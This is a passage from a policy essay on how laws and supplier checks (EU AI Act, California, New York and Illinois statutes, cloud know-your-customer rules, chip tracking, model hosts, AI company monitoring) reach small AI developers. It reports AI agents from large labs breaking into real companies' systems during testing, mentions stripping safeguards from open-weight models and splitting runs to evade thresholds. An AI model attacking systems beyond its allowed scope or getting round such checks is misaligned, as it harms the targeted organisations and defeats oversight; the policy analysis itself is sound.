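Removing the safeguards from such a model and publishing the result is a still narrower activity. If any activity in AI should require a medical-style licence, it may be this one, because some people have good reasons to do it. Safety researchers need to know how easily safeguards can be removed and how a model behaves without them. A licence would let them share altered models with each other while forbidding everyone else to release them. If nobody had a good reason to do this, a ban would be simpler, as China decided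 about gene-edited embryos.

Even if the law chose the right activity to license, that activity would be harder to police in AI than in medicine. He Jiankui needed parents, embryos and a clinic to create gene-edited babies, and he announced the result under his own name, while the person who invented deepfakes needed only a computer and posted under a username. Model weights are also easy to send across borders, so a licence in one country would bind only the developers its courts could reach.

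### Who pays, and whether quality improves

A licence on the PE model would keep out many of the people who have contributed to AI. The students who copied GPT-2 in 2019 could not have had four years of professional experience, and some hobbyists have no relevant degree. Insurance might be a bigger obstacle than the exam. Knight and Leveson mentioned malpractice premiums as high as $50,000 a year in some professions, even for people with a good record. At today's prices, $50,000 would pay for about 600 repeats of the experiments behind the Transformer. Sharma expects employers to buy the insurance, but people who work on their own would have to buy it themselves.

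Sharma argues that licensing individuals is at least better for competition than licensing companies or models, because engineers with a licence can leave and set up on their own. She is probably right about people like Mirendil's founders, who would pass the exam and could easily afford insurance, but a self-taught programmer would be worse off than now.

Practising doctors dominate American medical boards. Sharma accepts that they have used this power to limit entry to the profession, and that the boards are short of money and staff and don't enforce their standards properly. The problem could be worse on an AI board, because a handful of companies employ many of the people who have trained very large models. She proposes appointing as many members from outside the practising profession as from inside it, having a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards,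 and using competition law against boards that abuse their power. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on the government officials whose expertise she doubts elsewhere.

These drawbacks might be acceptable if licensing improved the quality of work, but the evidence that it does is rather poor. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with higher quality in only two of twelve studies, while most of the studies on prices found that it raised them. Sharma replies that the case against licensing is also poorly supported, and that even harsh critics accept licensing where customers can't judge quality. The second point is fair for AI, which customers find hard to judge. Many of the studies also cover occupations in which a bad practitioner does limited damage.

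The early record of licensing midwives is more favourable. Economists who compared American states and cities between 1900 and 1940 found that requiring midwives to be licensed cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. By then doctors knew a good deal about how infections spread in childbirth, and a midwife could learn to prevent many of them in a fairly short course. Nobody yet knows enough to write a similar course on judging whether a new AI model is safe to release.

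## Reading the law: which rules reach a small developer

The main laws on advanced AI set no qualifications for the people who build it. Most of them impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute, so a small group's duties depend largely on the size of its training run.

Lawmakers have settled on three compute thresholds: 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. At $3 per H100-hour, reaching the lowest would cost about $210,000 and take eight H100s almost a year. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost $21 million and take the same eight chips about a century, and reaching 10^26 would cost $210 million and take them about a thousand years.

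### Europe's two thresholds

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

Whoever puts such a model on the EU market is its "provider" and has to keep technical documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The office can demand documents, test models, order corrections, and impose fines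 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a hobbyist is therefore €15 million, though any actual fine has to be proportionate.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that it could do harm on a very large scale. Its provider must also test the model for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The Commission can put a model below this threshold in the same category if it is just as capable. The EU can therefore reach a small group with an unusually efficient method, but only after somebody notices the model, and by then its weights may be online.

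### Altering someone else's model

Most small developers alter models that somebody else pretrained. They become providers themselves if the alteration uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. If they can't find out that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Their paperwork only has to cover the alteration, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). But if the model poses systemic risk, they take on all the stricter duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

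Very few fine-tuners will come close to using a third of the compute used to train the original model. Sanderson and colleagues report that the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. A third of that is about 930,000 chip-hours, which would cost $2.8 million. Fine-tuning the same model by distillation reportedly cost $10,000, which would buy about 3,300 chip-hours, or less than 0.4% of the threshold.

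The rule therefore misses some of the alterations that people worry about most, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. However, the one-third figure is only a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the underlying test as whether someone has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission judges case by case. The Commission could argue that a person who strips the safeguards from a powerful model has significantly changed its systemic risk, even with little compute. But it has shown little sign of wanting to. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making small modifications shouldn't be "unduly burdened".

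### The open-source exemption

A small group whose model is large enough to fall under the rules can avoid some of the paperwork by making the model open source. The licence must let anyone use, alter and share it without commercial restrictions, and the developer can't make money from it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that charging only business users still counts as making money, as does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is collected purely for security.

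The exemption removes documentation duties. The copyright policy and training summary are still compulsory, and models with systemic risk get no exemption, as the news site Arab48 reported in October.

Some hobbyists may escape the rules altogether. Under the Act, putting a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. Someone who uploads a model for fun could argue that this is not a commercial activity. A start-up that gives away weights to attract customers would find that much harder to argue.

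### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. A student can therefore train and study a model without having any obligations to the Commission. Large laboratories use the same exemption, and this year it became controversial.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic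 e OpenAI* partly agreed, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules to the testing itself, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January.

The official's reading is sensible policy but hard to get from the text, because the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on whether it has hurt anyone. The Act doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a planned trial with human participants and official approval, which seems unlike an accidental break-in. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more broadly that the Act can cover systems a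 company uses only internally, for instance if its staff in the EU use the output. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks properly.

A win for the Commission wouldn't change much for small groups. Almost all of their models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so they have no duty to assess systemic risk. A developer whose agent runs on another company's model also isn't that model's provider.

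### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including any fine-tuning by the same developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who raise the alarm.

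Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have much heavier duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally.

Only these larger developers face SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have duties under the law, but if it ignored those duties, the attorney general couldn't seek these penalties.

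SB 53 doesn't cover people who download a frontier model and fine-tune it over a weekend. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, 10^26 operations of compute themselves. The operations someone else used to train the downloaded model don't count.

A less famous California law, AB 2013, covers much smaller developers. It requires anyone who develops a generative AI system that Californians can use, or who releases a substantial modification of one, to post documentation about its training data. The law has no compute or revenue threshold, so in principle it covers a student who fine-tunes a model and puts it on Hugging Face, though probably few hobbyists have heard of it.

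New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version lawmakers first passed was broader. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, though it exempted academic research at accredited universities, according to an analysis on JD Supra. It also covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. Lawmakers then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue test helps small groups with large budgets, since a company like Mirendil could easily spend $100 million on compute before it earned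 anything.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes further than the others by requiring an annual independent audit. The heaviest duties again start at $500 million in revenue, and many don't take effect until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

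### No federal law overrides the states yet

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement against some of those laws. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, and the state laws still stand.

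The bill most likely to change this is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It also uses the 10^26 threshold. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier models. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement.

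One power in the original bill would apply to frontier developers of any size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods made much smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to include them.

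A separate part of the same legislative package would, for three years, override state rules on how developers build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the override would cover AB 2013, the one California law discussed here that clearly reaches hobbyists.

### China registers services

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, have no compute or revenue threshold. They apply to anyone, including an individual, who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, developers register their models before launch, with a simpler procedure for apps built on a registered model.

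The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A researcher can therefore train a model of any size, while someone with a small chatbot and a few hundred users may have to register. This is almost the reverse of the American approach, and it gives the Chinese authorities far more control over small developers. But much of the system is designed to control what people can read, and it is a poor guide to which models could cause a catastrophe. The Measures don't mention open weights, so it isn't clear when uploading a model counts as offering a service.

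### Four developers

The EU and state rules on large models would treat four typical developers as follows:

| Developer | Training compute | EU rules for general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with eight H100s | About 10^23 FLOP after a year of non-stop training | None for a shorter run | None |
| Fine-tuner who spends $10,000 on DeepSeek-V3 | About 5 × 10^21 FLOP | None, unless the Commission finds a significant change | None |
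| Internet-wide run the size of Covenant-72B | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Basic duties, fewer if open source | None |
| Mirendil-Base | Up to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Basic duties if Mirendil releases it in the EU | None |

All four would have to document their training data if they released a generative system in California, and they might have to register if they offered a public service in China.

In an internet-wide training run, it can also be unclear who is responsible. The Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a joint project as the provider. This works for today's runs because they have named organisers, but it wouldn't work if anonymous volunteers ran the software and nobody was in charge. SB 53 would be hard to apply even with a named organiser. If 10,000 people each contributed 10^22 FLOP to a frontier model, none of them would individually have used 10^26, and the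 organiser could argue that the contributors' compute wasn't its own.

The figure for Mirendil-Base, which one researcher built with AI agents, is an estimate from its budget. At $2.50 per H100-hour, $10 million buys 4 million hours. An H100 that performs 10^15 operations a second at 40% use would do

4 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

in that time. At $3 an hour, the total falls to 4.8 × 10^24. Some of the money also went on small experiments, so the final run was smaller still.

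But the model could be closer to the EU's stricter threshold than this estimate suggests. Mirendil rents Google's chips, which may be cheaper for the same work. An H100 can also perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which would raise the estimate to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model above the threshold for the same money. Even without either change, Barnett's figure of a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar implies that $10 million will buy 10^25 FLOP in about two years and 10^26 in about eleven.

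Mirendil's largest model is harder to classify. If it has 2 trillion parameters, uses all of them on every token and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, training takes about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it uses only a tenth of its parameters on each token and trains on a tenth as much text, training takes about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. In the first case, Mirendil would be a frontier developer under California law, but without $500 million in revenue it would have only the lighter duties.

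### Why lawmakers left small developers out

Lawmakers mostly left small developers out on purpose. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said it added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The committee set the threshold at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. The legislature also wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to follow the frontier of research without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

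The argument about the burden of compliance is a good one. A volunteer who has to do two weeks of paperwork before giving away a model will probably keep it private or post it anonymously, and neither would make anyone much safer. Research would suffer too, because students and independent testers often learn by altering models in ways that a cautious official might refuse to approve.

A compute threshold is also practical because developers can usually predict before they start whether they will cross it, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. California will review its definitions every year from 2027, and its Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check.

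Compute thresholds weaken over time because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right that the compute needed to match an existing model falls at least 16-fold a year, then a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be matched next year with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount used for Mirendil-Base. All three states would exempt the new model. California's legislature anticipated this in SB 53, which finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

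Compute thresholds also don't cover new methods, since publishing bloc97's formula or Muon involved no large training run. Sanderson and colleagues argue that oversight should include ways to anticipate and perhaps guide research on algorithms, which a compute threshold can't do.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Some lawmakers now decide which developers a law covers partly by the size of the company. This makes sense because many of the dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company may use an unreleased system for its own research, guard its model weights badly or run thousands of agents without proper oversight. A rule about the company can cover all of these, and the developer can't avoid it by splitting its work among several smaller models.

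Which small groups a law reaches depends on its thresholds. The original FRONTIER Act puts its fuller duties only on frontier developers that, over three years, both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with no customers would therefore escape those duties however much it spent. Under Anthropic's proposal, either high revenue or heavy research spending is enough. That is better, because a team funded by investors can be as capable as one with paying customers and has less reason to care about its public reputation.

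Any of these rules would firmly exempt ordinary hobbyists, who wouldn't have to worry that cheaper chips might one day push their models over a compute threshold. But the exemption would hold even if one of them built something dangerous. Company-based rules are therefore a good way to decide who should write risk plans and pay for audits, but rules about who may publish a model that helps people make weapons need to depend on what the model can do and apply to everyone.

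### Laws that apply to anyone

Much of the law already applies regardless of a developer's size. Someone who clones a voice to steal money commits fraud, whether they used a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or a free app. The same goes for hacking, blackmail and theft.

Criminal law often depends on what a person knew or intended. It applies much more readily to someone who sends an agent to break into a bank than to someone whose agent breaks in while trying to do something else. A careless developer may worry more about a lawsuit than about prosecution.

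The law on intimate images has recently started to cover the people who make the tools. The American Take It Down Act applies only to publishers and platforms, but since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, Help Net Security reports. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to banned practices. It's less clear how the ban applies to a general face-swapping program whose makers forbid pornography but can't prevent it, or to a hobbyist who has never put anything on the market.

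Other EU rules in force since August, which also have no compute threshold, require chatbots to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes to carry a label. Yannic Kilcher's bots, which posed as people on 4chan, would probably break the chatbot rule if he aimed them at Europeans today.

Data protection law can apply as soon as a developer collects information about people. European law exempts purely personal activities, but the exemption wouldn't cover somebody who scraped strangers' photos and published a face-recognition model. Clearview AI was a tiny company when it started scraping photos for face recognition, and European regulators later fined it.

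Product safety law mostly applies to people who sell things. A five-person company that sells an AI medical device has to meet the same basic safety requirements as a large manufacturer. The AI Act will add rules for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed those until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These rules usually won't cover a volunteer who posts the underlying model for free, so the company that puts the model into a product has to make sure it works.

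## Checks on suppliers: chips, cloud services, model hosts and AI companies

Laws against fraud or hacking apply to everyone, but someone who works at home under a username can be hard for the police to find. The companies that supply such people are usually easy to find. Google lent Connor Leahy the chips for his copy of GPT-2, Hugging Face hosted GPT-4chan, and OpenClaw needs a language model that usually comes from a big developer. A government that can't watch thousands of programmers could require companies like these to identify their customers and turn some of them away. Cloud companies, chip makers, model-hosting sites and AI companies could all do some of this, but they know very different things about the people they serve.

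### Cloud companies

Most small groups that wanted more than a few data-centre chips would rent them by the hour from a cloud company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that these companies follow "know your customer" rules like those for banks. When a customer's training run approached a compute threshold, the cloud company would have to establish who owns and runs the customer's business, check this against government records, and ask what the computing is for. It would report customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of money is unclear or who want far more compute than leading models normally need.

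A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it can work out the total FLOP from its own invoices without looking at anyone's data. It can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas a chip maker can't take back a chip it has sold.

The high threshold is a problem for anyone worried about small groups. Egan and Heim suggest setting it at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Mirendil-Base, which had a budget of less than $10 million, would probably have stayed below it. Egan and Heim chose a high threshold because information about every model would be too much to be useful and would burden the industry. They accept that some much smaller models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

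A lower threshold seems workable up to a point. It's reasonable to ask for identification from anyone about to spend $210,000, the price of 10^23 FLOP. But that threshold would still miss a $10,000 fine-tuning job, and one low enough to catch it would also cover a huge number of students and ordinary businesses.

Banking also shows how people get around thresholds. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports. Congress later made this a crime. A developer could similarly split a training run among several accounts or cloud companies, and training methods like DiLoCo have made this easier. Cloud companies could catch some of this by comparing records, though Egan and Heim warn that competition law may limit what rivals can share.

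A cloud company can't easily confirm what a customer says about its plans. Training a model and running one both take a lot of computing power, so heavy use alone doesn't show which the customer is doing. Some cloud services are also designed to prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. Checking a handful of very large cloud customers would cost a tiny fraction of the roughly $40.7 billion that US financial institutions spent on preventing financial crime in 2022, but the cost would rise quickly if the checks covered everyone.

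In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered much smaller customers, including individual students, but only foreign ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said she didn't want "non-state actors" or China training models on American clouds, according to Asia Financial's *US Plans New Rules for Cloud Firms*.

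Commenters on an earlier version told the department that cloud companies normally ask for an email address and a payment method but have no common standard. Some expected serious criminals to get around any identity check. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the draft's definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover almost any website where people can type something in. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include civil-society groups and academics as well as technology companies, raised a separate concern about collecting and disclosing users' data in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024).

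The department seems never to have put the proposal into force. In January 2026 it still didn't regard cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

The US Commerce Department changed its policy in November. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre that they know will rent a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The limit equals the peak speed of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, so a Chinese company could stay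 just under the limit and still train a fairly large model.

The rule changes almost nothing for small groups. It doesn't apply to an American hobbyist, and a Chinese one is very unlikely to rent 750 chips. But it shows how much checking a government can demand. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that data-centre operators may have to ask about their customers' customers. A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

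The legal basis is less solid. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate had not passed it when NDTV Profit published *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* in November.

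### Chips

A group that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud company, so some proposals apply to the chips themselves. The most modest is to check where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, which isn't law yet, would require such checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to this year's defence bill.

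In one version of location verification, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration with H100s.

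In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips.

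All this is meant to catch smuggling to China. A location check shows which country a chip is in, but not what its owner is doing with it, so someone with eight H100s in a garage in Ohio would pass. It also can't switch the chip off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to run and would have to verify it before connecting. That could affect small groups, depending on who could get a licence and whether small owners were exempt.

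Other proposals would limit how many chips anyone may own without supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to house it in a facility open to inspectors, and governments would register the type, number and location of the chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, have a very fast connection or work together on the same job, so a group couldn't get around the rule by putting eight chips in each of three houses and linking them.

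The number 16 fits the treaty's limits on training, which would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but take two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist could therefore exceed the lower limit in secret, but exceeding the upper one would be rather impractical.

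Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that individuals should be allowed to own no more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the book's website, they admit that something would be lost under this limit. But they think that setting the limit too low would only delay some interesting projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone. This is a good argument for caution only if they are right about superintelligence.

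Neither limit would affect most small groups. A $10,000 fine-tuning run of DeepSeek-V3 would take 16 H100s about nine days and use less than 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would have to approve it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, since it needs about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The owner of the chips could run agents on such a model continuously without telling anyone.

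Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. According to the notes to the draft treaty, a cluster of 100,000 chips is easy to find and one of 10,000 probably is too, but 1,000 is uncertain and anything below 100 may be quite difficult. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable". Barnett found that roughly half of the important innovations needed no more hardware than that.

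Sales records would help with new chips. But under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of individual chips, with no compulsory register, because its drafters expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for. They also rely on whistleblowers, who are little use against someone who works alone. A black market already exists. Transformer cites a report that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s despite American export controls.

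The limit would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved. The drafters assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability drops threefold a year. To hold ability constant, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. At 16-fold a year, the bottom of MIRI's estimate for catching up with existing models, it would fall to a single chip in the first year. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their treaty would also restrict research.

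Haldar argues in *AI doomers will doom us* that monitoring AI chips would end in policing all computation, because people could also train AI on ordinary processors. They could in principle, but ordinary processors are far too slow to train a large model in practice, and hardly anyone has a $30,000 H100 chip at home. The worry becomes more convincing if the limit for monitoring keeps falling towards the hardware people have at home.

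The drafters concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company might build superintelligence, leaving one to ten people in control of it, which would be a much worse concentration of power. This argument may persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others will mainly see a new system of surveillance.

### Model hosts

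Many small groups can work without a big cluster or a cloud account, but they still need somewhere to publish their models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied two of the largest model-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. It found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", almost all of them designed to make realistic pictures of a particular person. Users downloaded these models about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

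About 80% of these model variants used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an existing model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Many makers reported using as few as 20 pictures. According to one online tutorial, training takes 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, the amount on a good gaming card. Checks on chips or cloud services would not detect training on this scale.

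Hawkins and colleagues examined about 2,000 deepfake models in more detail, and 96% depicted women. Not all of the women were famous. One person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any pictures, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Their figures don't measure how many pictures people made or how many of those pictures were sexual, but 4,998 of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy".

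The sites' rules may have made some difference. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, while Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site but not models that could produce them. Hawkins and colleagues looked at fairly popular models from two leading families and classed 3.8% of those on Hugging Face (197 of 5,158) as deepfake models, compared with 18.5% on Civitai (1,884 of 10,191). The comparison is rough because they filtered the two sites differently and the sites attract different users. Hugging Face also clearly wasn't enforcing its rule consistently.

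Civitai was much better at enforcing a rule it took more seriously, its ban on realistic depictions of children. The study found no models designed to make them, and the company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models meant for producing child sexual abuse material.

Banning persistent offenders could also help a lot. Of the 2,804 users who uploaded the 34,439 models, 1,397 uploaded only one each. The other half uploaded 33,042 models, or 96% of the total, and one user uploaded 975. Some banned users would come back under new names, but the bans would still inconvenience them.

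Civitai depended on card payments, and in May 2025 it banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. But that July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Files can also circulate in private groups, where no host sees them.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts could demand evidence of consent before they accept a model of a real person. This would block some harmless uses, such as satire of politicians. It would also take a lot of staff time, as Hugging Face already had over 1.2 million models when they wrote. It would still be one of the easier checks on small groups, because a deepfake model usually has the victim's name in the title. Hosts would find it much harder to spot a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the title might not hint at that and somebody would have to test the model.

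### AI companies

A group that relies on AI agents often rents them from a large developer. The developer can see more of the group's activity than any other supplier because every instruction passes through its servers. Scher notes that many AI companies already use automated classifiers to look for prohibited uses. He thinks they could add AI research to the list fairly easily, but would find it hard to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring was complete.

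AI companies can also check their customers' identities. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that wanted to build on some of its most advanced models to verify themselves with a government-issued ID. A company could reserve its riskiest capabilities, such as advanced hacking, for customers it has vetted more thoroughly, such as a hospital's security team. It can also close the accounts of people who misuse its models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The ban came after those attacks but may have prevented others.

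Screening can flag mostly innocent people because dangerous users are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious harm, and that its classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be dangerous. The company would have to pay people to review thousands of cases or ban many innocent customers. False flags would probably hurt small groups more than large firms, which have contracts and a contact at the company. Independent safety researchers might be hurt most, because their questions can look a lot like an attacker's.

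AI companies also have a conflict of interest. They already forbid customers from using their models to build competing products, and the monitoring that could expose a dangerous project could also expose a promising rival. If a government made AI companies decide who may use their agents for AI research, it would let them choose their competitors. A right of appeal to an independent body would help, but the body would have to rule quickly to be useful to a start-up.

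All these checks stop working when a group runs an open-weight model on its own chips. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, and no company sees what they do afterwards. The best open-weight models aren't far behind the best closed ones, so a group that avoids scrutiny this way gives up little capability. Stricter rules for rented models would give people another reason to switch, whether they have something to hide or just dislike being watched.

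Here is what suppliers could notice about four kinds of developer if the proposed checks were in force:

| Developer | Cloud company | Chip rules | Model host | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of deepfake models with a gaming card | Nothing | Nothing | The model, if published | Nothing |
| Fine-tuner who spends $10,000 on rented chips | Who pays, and for how many chip-hours | Nothing about this person's own hardware | The model, if published | Nothing, if the original model is open-weight |
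| Owner of eight H100s who runs open-weight agents | Nothing | Perhaps a record of the sale | Perhaps a download | Nothing |
| Researcher who rents both agents and a large cluster | Identity, owners and stated purpose | A large, monitored data centre | The model, if published | Every instruction to the agents |

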